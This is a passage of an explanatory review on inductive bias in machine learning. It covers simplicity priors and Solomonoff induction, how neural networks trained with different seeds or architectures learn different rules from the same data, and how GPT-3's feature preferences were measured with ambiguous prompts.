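| Arithmetic and powers | 2^(n−1): 7 symbols | polynomial: 29 symbols | $2^{110}$ to 1 for doubling | 32 |
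| Arithmetic, powers and "choose" | 2^(n−1): 7 symbols | nC4+nC2+1: 9 symbols | 1,024 to 1 for doubling | 32 |
| Polynomials only | no formula | polynomial: 29 symbols | doubling has no weight | 31 |
| Arithmetic, powers and a symbol R for the circle count | 2^(n−1): 7 symbols | Rn: 2 symbols | 34 million to 1 for circle regions | 31 |

In the third language, no formula doubles forever. A polynomial can match the first $N$ terms of the doubling sequence, but it needs degree $N-1$, so the formula gets longer with every term. Exactly one polynomial of degree four or less passes through the five given terms, and it is the circle rule. A learner that had only polynomials and preferred low degrees would predict 31.

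The first language has a symbol for powers because its users need them, and a geometer who needed the circle count every day might well have a symbol for that. The fourth language still looks rigged, much as "grue" does, but the five terms give no basis for choosing between the languages.

Some Bayesians think a learner doesn't need a simplicity prior. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) cites David MacKay's point that Bayesian inference has Occam's razor built in, because a flexible family of rules spreads its probability over many possible datasets and has little left for the one that occurs. Suppose one family gives equal weight to the sequences $a^{n-1}$ for $a$ from 1 to 10. The five observed terms then have a likelihood of 1/10. A polynomial of degree four can pass through any five values, so if each term may be any whole number from 1 to 20, the polynomial family has 3.2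 million members and, with equal weights, the likelihood is 1 in 3.2 million. The data therefore favour the powers by 320,000 to 1, without any assumption that powers are simpler.

This is the size principle again, applied to families of rules, and the result depends on how one forms the families. If the circle rule is in a family of two, with "count the crossings" as the other member, the likelihood rises to 1/2 and the odds become 5 to 1 in favor of the circle rule.

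### What the invariance theorem guarantees

A defender of the simplicity prior can fairly object to the polynomial language, because it isn't universal. In a universal language without a symbol for powers, a programmer can still write "start at 1 and double it $n-1$ times", so doubling has a finite description. For any two universal languages $U$ and $V$, the *invariance theorem* states that

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every } x,$$

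where $c$ depends on the two languages but not on $x$. To prove it, write an interpreter for $V$ in $U$. Put this interpreter in front of any $V$ program and the result is a $U$ program that does the same thing. The complexity of $x$ in $U$ can therefore exceed its complexity in $V$ by no more than the length of the interpreter, and the same argument works in the other direction.

The constant hardly matters for long data. If the longer interpreter is 1,000 bits long and the string is a million bits long, the two complexities differ by at most a thousandth of a bit per symbol.

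With five examples, the constant $c$ can outweigh everything else. A change of language can make one rule up to $c$ bits longer and its rival up to $c$ bits shorter, which changes the odds between them by a factor of up to $2^{2c}$. For an interpreter of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of program text, this factor can reach $2^{2000}$. Only examples on which the rules disagree can offset it, and the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 contains none. If one label in ten is wrong, each such example provides $\log_2 9$, or about 3.2, bits of evidence, so offsetting 2,000 bits takes about 630 of them, all favouring the same rule.

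The theorem does guarantee that if one rule is more than $2c$ bits shorter than another in the first language, it is also shorter in the second. In any two languages with reasonably short interpreters, the doubling rule is therefore shorter than a list of a billion arbitrary numbers that happens to begin 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. The geometric and arithmetic rules in puzzle 3a301edc each take only a line or two to write, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that their order will be the same in both languages.

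*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains that for any two fixed machines, the difference per symbol shrinks to zero as the sequence gets longer, but that the difference can be "literally anything" if someone fixes the sequence before choosing the machines. The second case applies to a person given an ARC puzzle or five numbers.

When Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence of bits, the number of wrong predictions is at most about the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that for any number $m$ there are universal machines on which every program is longer than $m$ bits. On such a machine, this limit allows the method to get all of its first $m$ predictions wrong.

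### The search for a neutral language

Sterkenburg uses a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter to make the objection precise. The priors one can get from the coin-tossing construction by changing the universal machine are the same as those one can get by spreading weight over every "effective" source of data, roughly those whose probabilities a program can approximate, with weights that are also effective. Choosing a machine therefore means choosing the weights of a Bayesian prior, and no principle singles out one machine as the natural one.

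The theorem also reveals a gap in a popular argument for Occam's razor. According to the argument, Solomonoff's method prefers compressible data and provably converges on the truth whenever the source is effective, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. But any Bayesian learner with a countable list of sources converges if it gives the true one some weight. Solomonoff's method converges because it includes every effective source, and Sterkenburg concludes that its apparent preference for simplicity is really the assumption that the source is effective.

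For an agent that acts as well as predicts, a bad choice of machine can do permanent damage. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which has a universal prior over environments and takes whichever action has the highest expected reward. They construct a "dogmatic" prior around an arbitrary computable policy. This prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but permanently stops giving reward once it deviates. Everything the agent experiences under the policy fits the normal environment and the punishing one equally well, so the odds between them never change. The agent therefore keeps following the policy unless its expected reward falls close to zero. For example, if the policy predicts only one bit in three correctly in a prediction game, the agent will stick with it, even though random guessing would get half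 right.

Defenders of the prior reply that nobody would choose such a machine, and Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural. One could allow only machines that have a short interpreter on some reference machine and can run the reference machine with a short interpreter, but Leike and Hutter observe that this moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. The requirement also excludes less than one might hope, because a dogmatic machine can run the reference machine with an interpreter of about ten bits if the agent abandons the policy only when its expected reward drops below one in a thousand. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find natural machines without using a reference machine. He imagined machines that simulate one another at random, with short interpreters more likely, and looked for a stable long-run distribution over them, but none exists.

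Another defence of the universal prior is that it is "Pareto optimal", meaning that no other predictor does at least as well in every environment and better in some. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves this. The result doesn't help to choose a language, because every universal language yields a prior with the same property. For agents that act, Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, even bad ones.

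Convergence gives defenders a better reply. If a computable process $\rho$ generates the data, then

$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\rho)}\,\rho(x).$$

A badly chosen language can make $K(\rho)$ very large, but $K(\rho)$ stays fixed as the data grow. The predictions therefore approach those of $\rho$ with probability one under every universal language.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) identifies a problem with this reply. The prior is uncomputable, so its defenders usually propose using a computable approximation, but no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the prior. A defender can therefore use convergence to answer the worry about language, or approximation to answer the worry about computability, but not both.

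Convergence also doesn't extend to cases the training data leave open. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024), Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues adapt the Solomonoff prior to a model given prompts that could never occur in its training text. How the model completes such a prompt depends on the prior weights, even with unlimited training data.

Solomonoff long looked for an objective machine, but he eventually accepted that the choice was subjective and treated it as part of a learner's prior information. This is probably the most defensible form of the simplicity prior, though it gives up the claim to neutrality. On this view, a short symbol for powers reflects experience that doubling is common, and a learner with different experience would have good reason to use a different language.

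### What untrained networks compute

Researchers can measure which functions a neural network favors before training by repeatedly setting its weights at random and counting how often it computes each function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations of values, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions. The researchers sampled up to ten billion random settings of the weights.

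Some functions came up repeatedly in the ten billion draws, which would almost certainly all have been different if every function were equally likely. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, in which the function of rank $r$ has a probability proportional to $1/r$. The fitted formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1% and the rarest a probability 39 orders of magnitude lower. That range is an extrapolation, since ten billion draws can directly show only about ten orders of magnitude.

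Valle Pérez and colleagues measured each function's simplicity by writing it as a string of 128 output bits and calculating the string's Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when later parts of a string repeat earlier ones. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. Probability also correlated with the length of the shortest Boolean expression for a function, and with two measures of how readily the output changes when an input does. The measures correlated with each other but differed in which regularities they detected.

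These measurements therefore depend on a language too, because the Lempel-Ziv score requires an order for the 128 inputs. In ordinary counting order, "copy the first bit" becomes 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which is highly compressible. In a scrambled order, the same function would look random. The result is still informative, because the functions the network tends to produce are ones that people also find regular, at least on these measures.

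A network's parameter count is a poor measure of its simplicity in this sense. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that did best on new cases had around 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data.

### From random weights to trained networks

People train networks by gradient descent, which changes the weights step by step to reduce the error. This could favour different functions from those found by drawing random weights until a setting fits. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis, 2021) compares the probability of each function among random settings that fit the training set, which is the Bayesian posterior, with the probability that gradient descent ends at that function. The comparison needs no measure of simplicity. According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's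 razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), the two distributions agreed to a first approximation for many datasets and architectures. The 2025 team repeated the test on seven-bit functions and again found close agreement.

The 2025 paper also fills a gap in the earlier evidence. Researchers had shown that networks prefer simple functions and that they generalise well, but they couldn't vary the preference much to test whether it explained the good generalisation. Mingard and colleagues used networks with ten layers of 40 tanh units, in which widening the spread $\sigma_w$ of the random starting weights weakens the preference for simple functions, again by the Lempel-Ziv measure. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64.

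About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit 64 examples perfectly. A learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the unseen inputs, as with Mitchell's unbiased program. When the target was simple, networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ made far fewer errors on the unseen inputs than networks with $\sigma_w = 8$. When the target was very complex, both did badly. Over 1,000 random initializations, networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ usually learned a function simpler than the target, while those with $\sigma_w = 8$ usually learned a more complex one, although both fit the training examples perfectly.

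Yet the networks with $\sigma_w = 8$ are also more likely to compute a given simple function than a given complex one, and their simplest functions are about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. This is not enough to make a random network likely to compute a simple function, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of a single function falls as $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its complexity in bits, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to land at any level of complexity. If it falls only as $2^{-0.9K}$, functions with a complexity of 120 bits are together about 1,000 times as likely as those with 20 bits. The networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ were close to the point where the effects cancel.

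Mingard and colleagues then tried to predict the results of training from the untrained network alone. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs fits $m$ random examples with probability about $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. They multiplied this likelihood, which doesn't depend on the network, by the prior they had measured from random weights. The product matched the main trends in the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned, for three targets and several training set sizes.

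Evidence from larger tasks is less direct, because the networks were too big for the researchers to calculate the likelihoods. On 1,000 handwritten digits and on 5,000 small photographs, networks with wider starting weights again did worse on new images. The researchers measured complexity with the "critical sample ratio", an estimate of how densely the boundaries between labels are packed. They also allow that gradient descent adds useful biases, and suggest that much of the progress in models like GPT-4 comes from biases beyond the one present in random weights.

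### Transformers

Mészáros and colleagues report a finding by Goldblum and colleagues that language models favour sequences of low complexity even when their weights are random. In their own experiment, Mészáros and colleagues tracked a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, as it trained on strings such as *aabb* and *aaabbb*. These strings obey two rules: all the *a*'s come before the *b*'s, and there are equally many of each. At the start, the model spread its probability roughly evenly over strings of eight letters. It first came to favour strings with the *a*'s in front, whatever their number, and later narrowed these to strings with equal numbers of each letter.

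Mészáros and colleagues consider the ordering rule the simpler of the two and take the result as a sign of a simplicity preference. They argue this informally, without calculating the complexity of either rule. Another possible explanation is that the ordering rule is easier to learn by predicting one letter at a time, because a single misplaced letter breaks it, while unequal numbers of letters show only when the string ends.

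Another of their tests shows that a rule can be short in English but hard for a transformer. The training strings began with *b* and contained an even number of *a*'s. Given ordinary prompts, the transformer produced strings with an even number of *a*'s only 39% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, with wide variation between runs. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a memory, did so 93% of the time, though the two had almost the same test loss. A network with a running memory can track whether the count is even using one bit that flips at each *a*, but transformers are known to struggle with this calculation. Some researchers therefore measure simplicity for transformers by the length of a program in RASP-L, a small language whose operations imitate those of a transformer.

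### When the simpler rule is the shallow one

A preference for simple rules helps when the intended rule is simple, and can do harm when it isn't. In the photographs of birds and cars, "nature in the background" is plausibly a much simpler rule than any rule that recognises a bird from every angle, so a learner that prefers simplicity will tend to choose the background rule. The wrong rules that people and models propose for grid puzzles also tend to be shorter than the right ones.

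*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends a prior against simple solutions to hard problems. Evolution took millions of years to solve the problems that interest machine-learning researchers, and engineers have worked on them for decades, so a trivial solution probably doesn't exist. If one appears to work, even on held-out data, it is most likely using a superficial feature that will fail when conditions change. The paper proposes using a small network to detect such shortcuts. If the small network does well on a hard task, the dataset probably contains a shortcut. But a good score could also mean that the task is easy, so someone has to judge its difficulty beforehand.

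## Networks with equal training scores that learn different rules

Training a neural network is partly random, because a number called the random seed usually sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. If the examples determined the rule, networks that differed only in their seed would all learn the same one. But the experiments with random weights suggest that training works roughly like sampling from a posterior. If so, when two rules fit the examples equally well and have posterior probabilities of 70% and 30%, about 70 of every 100 networks should learn the first and about 30 the second.

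Repeating a run with new seeds can reveal that more than one rule fits the training examples equally well, but it doesn't show why a network learns one rule rather than another. To find that out, researchers have to keep the examples the same and change the learner.

### Fifty copies of an image classifier

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies the word "underspecified" to a training pipeline, the whole procedure that turns data into a model. A pipeline is underspecified if, with the data and architecture fixed, it could still return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. This condition is looser than requiring several rules to fit every example, because two models can have the same score and make different mistakes.

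Underspecification differs from cases where learning the wrong rule improves the score. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they thought were cancerous, and a classifier trained on the photographs relied heavily on the ink. Using the ink improves accuracy on held-out photographs from the same clinics, so every copy of the classifier should learn to use it. If the pipeline is underspecified, different copies should have different faults.

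Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic, with no neural network. The number of infected people $I$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \frac{I}{D},$$

where $N$ is the population, $S$ is the number of people who can still catch the disease, $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, $S$ is almost equal to $N$, so infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts reveal this difference but not the two numbers behind it. A $\beta$ of 0.3 with a $D$ of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a $\beta$ of 0.7 with a $D$ of 2 days. In the first case about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data, the forecast depended on the value of $D$ at which the fitting procedure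 started.

For their image experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, from the same pretrained weights. They then tested every copy on ordinary held-out photographs, corrupted versions of them, and ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unusual settings.

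| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

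The accuracy of the ResNet copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones. Their accuracy differed little, however, when the brightness was changed. Their average scores on ObjectNet were also close, but two ResNet copies typically gave different labels to 51% of the images. They also disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs, despite their tied scores.

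The team's language experiment used BERT, an early transformer model. They pretrained it from scratch five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out which of two people a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on held-out text. The researchers then used sentences in which one of the two people is identified by profession and the wording makes clear who the pronoun refers to. A model that relies on stereotypes is still more likely to link "she" to a nurse than to a mechanic.

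Across the models, the correlation between the effect of the pronoun's gender and the percentage of women in each profession in the United States ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the type. Accuracy on the ordinary test hardly predicted the correlation. Models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run tended to resemble one another, which suggests that part of the difference arose before fine-tuning.

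D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Two copies gave equally well-calibrated probabilities for the four types of camera in the training data, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type. A hospital would have to test its copy on its own cameras to find out which one it had.

### One hundred copies of BERT

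McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already run a similar experiment with more fine-tuning runs from a single pretrained model. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

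In MNLI, if all the words of the second sentence appear in the first, the first usually implies the second. A model can therefore do well by checking for shared words and ignoring who did what to whom. A diagnostic test called HANS contains pairs on which this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".

| Test | Lowest of 100 copies | Highest of 100 copies |
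|---|---|---|
| MNLI, held-out pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% |
| HANS, subject followed by a phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 76% |
| HANS, passive sentences | 0% | 4% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on HANS. The best copy scored only modestly above that on swapped subjects and objects, and every copy failed on passives. So the copies differed in how consistently they applied the word-matching shortcut, rather than in whether they had learned the intended rule. Some applied the shortcut almost without exception.

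The two rules didn't fit MNLI equally well either. Its held-out pairs include a few in which the sentences share most of their words but the first doesn't imply the second. In one, a man leaves one horse behind and borrows another, and the second sentence swaps the horses. All 100 copies got this pair wrong, but such pairs were evidently too rare to affect the overall score much.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with their five newly pretrained models. Their MNLI scores again fell within about one percentage point of each other, and a model's rank on MNLI had almost no relation to its rank on HANS.

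These results are dated, since even the largest BERT had only 340 million parameters, but later work has helped to explain them. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues about the 100 original copies. The copies that did relatively well on the shared-word pairs and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss, a measure of a model's error. The weights of two copies in the same group are connected by a path along which the loss stays low, but a ridge of higher loss separates the groups. Small differences at the start of fine-tuning could therefore send a model into either basin.

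Larger models may learn the intended rule more reliably. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The share of successful runs grew with network size. Single-layer transformers perfectly added numbers of the lengths used in training but never succeeded on the longer ones, however wide they were.

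Zhao and colleagues also found two clusters among 80 partly re-randomised copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small modern language model, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version gave consistent results on the same data. But the two clusters differed in whether the model had learned to answer multiple-choice questions at all, which was part of its training. The clusters therefore differed in how well they fit the training data, so this result is weaker evidence about models with equal training scores.

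### Language models with the same loss

Large language models train on so much text that their loss can come close to its minimum on new text as well as old. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that models in this state can still differ greatly on unfamiliar prompts. If $p$ is the distribution of the text and $q$ is the model's distribution, the model's expected loss exceeds the minimum by

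$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

A text $x$ that never occurs has $p(x) = 0$ and adds nothing to the sum, so two models can both reach the minimum and still complete an impossible prompt differently.

Few real prompts are strictly impossible, but a rare prompt affects a model's average loss almost as little as an impossible one. If one text in a million contains a certain kind of prompt, and the model's loss on those texts is 5 units too high, its average loss rises by only 5 millionths of a unit.

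Reizinger and colleagues prove a result of this kind for in-context learning. They start with an idealised source of text for which a perfect predictor can learn a task from the examples in a prompt. They then copy this predictor, changing only its behaviour on text in the form of a long list of worked examples, where the copy ranks the second-best answer above the best. The copy always fails to learn from such prompts, but they become exponentially rarer as the list grows, so for long enough lists the copy's loss is arbitrarily close to the minimum. The proof shows that such a model exists but not that training would ever produce one, and Reizinger and colleagues attribute real language models' ability to learn in context to inductive biases.

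Another test of the argument used a small transformer trained on strings like *aabb*, in which the *a*'s come first and the numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s are equal. The test prompts broke the ordering rule. After *bbbaaabb*, for instance, no completion can put the *a*'s first, but adding *aa* would still make the numbers equal. No training string starts this way, so the training data doesn't determine whether a model should keep the counting rule once the ordering rule has been broken.

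Over 20 seeds, the transformer made the numbers equal for an average of 43.7% of these prompts, with individual seeds ranging from 34% to 63%. The researchers then trained two more versions with extra examples of broken prompts. The version whose extra examples ended with unequal numbers never followed the counting rule on the test prompts, while the version whose examples ended with equal numbers followed it 83% of the time. All three versions had almost the same test loss, between 0.020 and 0.022.

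The gap between 0% and 83% shows how little can be inferred about a network's behaviour from its loss, but those two versions were trained on different data. The range from 34% to 63% is better evidence that the same data can lead to different behaviour, because only the seed changed.

Mészáros and colleagues extended the experiment to six artificial languages and several architectures. The cleanest comparisons come from *aabb* and a three-letter version, *aabbcc*, because all four architectures in the table followed both rules perfectly on familiar prompts. The four were the transformer, the LSTM, xLSTM (a recent extension of the LSTM) and Mamba (a newer design without the transformer's attention mechanism).

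| Architecture | *aabb*: test loss | *aabb*: equal numbers on broken prompts | *aabbcc*: test loss | *aabbcc*: equal numbers on broken prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 66% | 0.024 | 19% |
| xLSTM | 0.019 | 44% | 0.017 | 12% |
| LSTM | 0.019 | 38% | 0.017 | 7% |
| Mamba | 0.019 | 30% | 0.017 | 10% |
| Random letters | – | 15% | – | 0.3% |

The transformer kept the counting rule most often but had the highest loss in both languages, so anyone choosing an architecture by loss would have rejected it. The exact percentages call for some caution because Mészáros and colleagues used five seeds and selected the highest accuracies. The results for *aabb* also varied so much between seeds that the order of the other three architectures is uncertain.

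### The same sentences, different grammar rules

In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained different network architectures on the same examples to turn statements into questions, such as "My yak does giggle" into "Does my yak giggle?" A network could learn a hierarchical rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, or a linear rule, which moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Both rules produce every question in the training set, but they give different results for "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". The hierarchical rule produces "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" and the linear rule produces "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

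The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that separate these rules and yet all learn the hierarchical one, so they must have an innate bias towards it. McCoy and colleagues wanted to know which features of a network could produce such a bias. They trained 100 copies of each architecture and used the first word of each question to tell which auxiliary the network had moved.

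The results depended on details with no obvious connection to grammar. The GRU, a relative of the LSTM, followed the hierarchical rule for 1% of the test sentences when it had no attention and for 78% when it had one type of attention (medians over the 100 copies). The LSTM stayed between 1% and 5% with any type of attention.

An LSTM's memory values can grow without limit, which makes it easier for the network to count words and so keep track of their order. When McCoy and colleagues confined these values to a fixed range, the share of hierarchical answers rose from 5% to 43%, while accuracy on ordinary held-out sentences stayed at 98%. The training examples were the same, so the rise came from the change to the network's prior.

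Neither the modified LSTM nor the GRU had a general preference for hierarchy. In a second task, the networks had to put "My zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The verb should agree with "zebra", but in the training sentences the nearest noun always gave the same answer. All the standard networks that learned this task made the verb agree with the nearest noun, including the types that had favoured the hierarchical rule for questions.

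Only one design was hierarchical on both tasks, with 99% on questions and 94% on tense. It processed each sentence along its parse tree, a diagram of how the words group into phrases. The researchers supplied the correct trees, which gave this network information that the others lacked. Its results depended on both that information and the tree-based design. With incorrect trees it scored 5% and 7%, and a GRU that received the correct groupings as brackets in the text scored 35% and 0%. Another network, designed to discover hierarchy for itself, followed the linear rule about 95% of the time on both tasks, so a designer's intention is evidently a poor guide to a network's bias.

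McCoy and colleagues then added training questions for which the two rules give different answers. Both the ordinary GRU and the tree-based network learned whichever rule the examples supported, and chose the right first word every time. Each architecture had made one rule more likely without ruling out the other, as a prior should.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found in *Sometimes I am a Tree* that transformers can learn the hierarchical rule without parse trees, but whether they do depends on the sentences that accompany the questions. In some training examples, the network only had to copy a statement. None of the 50 seeds produced the hierarchical rule when these statements had no clause between the subject and its verb, but most runs learned it when all of them had one, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Every run got 100% on familiar questions.

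When the training data mixed the two kinds of statement, some runs ended with 100% on the separating questions, some ended with 0%, and others kept switching between the rules during training. Qin and colleagues changed the data, not the prior. But copying a statement doesn't directly show the network how to form a question. It can affect which rule the network learns only if the network tends to reuse what it learned from one task in the other, and that tendency is part of its inductive bias.

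### Priors installed by training

Researchers can also change a network's prior without changing its architecture. According to *Learning to Learn a Language*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) used meta-learning to give their network a preference for certain formal languages. In meta-learning, a network trains on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones.

The paper's own model, from October 2026, is a transformer with about 300 million parameters, trained without any real text. Each training sequence is a stream of bytes produced by a new, randomly generated system of 8 to 32 linked variables that update one another step by step. Because the model never sees the same system twice, it can't rely on memorising one and has to infer each system from the bytes so far.

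The researchers then froze the model's weights and gave it Wikipedia articles in six languages. Random guessing gives a loss of eight bits per byte. After a million bytes, the model's loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. The model also learned several mathematical sequences. On the Rudin–Shapiro sequence, in which each term depends on the binary digits of its position, its loss fell from one bit per term to 0.04.

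The model predicted the binary digits of π no better than chance, even after a million digits. A short program can print those digits, so a learner with the Solomonoff prior would eventually predict them almost without error. The synthetic prior gives every finite sequence some probability, but it apparently gives the rule for π too little for the model to find it. A network of this size might also be unable to do the calculation, whatever its prior.

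The experiment shows that training on meaningless sequences can produce a prior that is useful for language. Some information about real text did influence the training, though, because the researchers chose the settings of their random systems by how well the trained model did on natural language. All these results come from one model with one prior, so they don't show that learners with different priors learn different rules from the same text. The modified LSTM is more direct evidence for that.

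### Training models to disagree

Repeating a run with new seeds finds a tie only if different seeds happen to land on different rules. Teney and colleagues search for ties deliberately. They train several networks on the same labelled images and penalise any two that rely on the same features. For each image, they calculate a network's input gradient $g$, which records how much a small change to each pixel would alter the output. The penalty for a pair of networks is

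$$\cos^2(g_1, g_2) = \frac{(g_1 \cdot g_2)^2}{\lVert g_1 \rVert^2\, \lVert g_2 \rVert^2}.$$

It is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular, in which case the small change that most affects one network has almost no effect on the other.

This penalty alone is too easy to satisfy. An image has thousands of pixels, so two networks could react to different patterns of meaningless noise and still classify every real photograph alike. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, which keeps the gradients close to the directions in which natural images vary. They learn these directions from unlabelled images, ideally including the kind the system will be used on.

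The result might be one network that recognises birds and another that recognises woodland, both scoring highly on the original data. Choosing between them still requires information from outside that data, but a single correctly labelled photograph of a bird in a street is now enough.

Choosing among more candidate networks takes only a few more labels. Suppose there are two possible labels and four networks, each relying on a different, unrelated feature, and one of those features is the intended one. If the new images combine the features at random, each of the three unintended networks matches the correct label half the time. The chance that any of them gets all ten labels right is at most $3/2^{10}$, or about 0.3%. Ten labels are enough because the original data have already eliminated almost every other rule, and the remaining rules often disagree on the new images. The person who writes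 the labels supplies the information about which rule was intended, as the answer key did for puzzle 3a301edc when the orchestrator submitted both of its border rules.

Extra labels can identify the intended rule only if it is among the candidates. Otherwise, they can at best show that every candidate is wrong. Teney and colleagues mention two methods from around the same time that train a pair of networks to disagree as much as possible on unfamiliar inputs. A pair would not be enough for one of their own tests, which uses collages with four separate features that each predict the label. Their experiments on real photographs also suggest that there are often far more than two predictive features.

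## Measuring a language model's prior with ambiguous examples

The experiments so far mostly changed the learner and kept the examples the same. Researchers studying a large language model someone else trained can often change only the prompt, so they have to infer the model's prior from its answers. One method is to show the model examples that two rules explain equally well, then ask about cases where the rules give different answers. Another is to use each answer to generate the data for the next question and see where the answers settle.

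### Sentiment or punctuation

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave ambiguous examples to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. Each prompt contained 16 texts, eight labelled 1 and eight labelled 0. In one test, the texts labelled 1 were positive reviews ending in an exclamation mark, and those labelled 0 were negative reviews ending in a full stop. The model then labelled new reviews in which sentiment and punctuation conflicted, such as a positive review ending in a full stop.

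A feature's score is the share of these new texts on which the model's label matches the feature. The two features conflict on every text, so their scores add up to 100%, and a score of 50% means the model has no preference. Si and colleagues averaged the scores over three sets of examples, each with 1,200 test texts. They also shuffled the examples and corrected for any general tendency of the model to answer 0 or 1.

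The reviews came from the film site IMDb and the business-review site Yelp. Three other datasets contained online comments (CivilComments), sentence pairs (MNLI) and yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). For each dataset, the researchers tested whether the models favored the label it was made for or other features. The older model, davinci, was trained only to predict text, while text-davinci-002 was also trained to follow instructions.

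| Label the dataset was made for | Competing feature | davinci: follows the dataset's label | text-davinci-002: follows the dataset's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review | Final punctuation | 98% | 99% |
| Positive or negative review | Length | 98% | 99% |
| Positive or negative review | Film or restaurant | 56% | 92% |
| Toxic or harmless comment | Words in capitals | 32% | 49% |
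| Whether one sentence implies the other | Genre of the text | 12% | 66% |
| Whether one sentence implies the other | Shared words | 31% | 61% |
| Yes or no | Shared words | 41% | 71% |

Both models almost always preferred sentiment to punctuation. On sentence pairs, davinci tended to use the competing feature, while text-davinci-002 tended to use the intended one. Si and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002's instruction training may have included similar tasks, though the two models' original training data also differed. OpenAI has since withdrawn both models.

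The scores are also a poor measure of how strong a preference is. The researchers set the *temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing an answer, to 0, so the models always gave their most probable label. A model would therefore score 100% for sentiment whether it gave the sentiment label a probability of 51% or 99% on every review.

### Attempts to change the preference

Si and colleagues then tried four ways of steering the models towards a chosen feature. They replaced the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words such as "long" and "short", added an instruction, or added a one-line explanation to each example. The fourth way was to replace half of the examples with ones on which the features conflict, labelled according to the chosen feature. The table gives the share of test reviews on which text-davinci-002 followed the chosen feature instead of sentiment.

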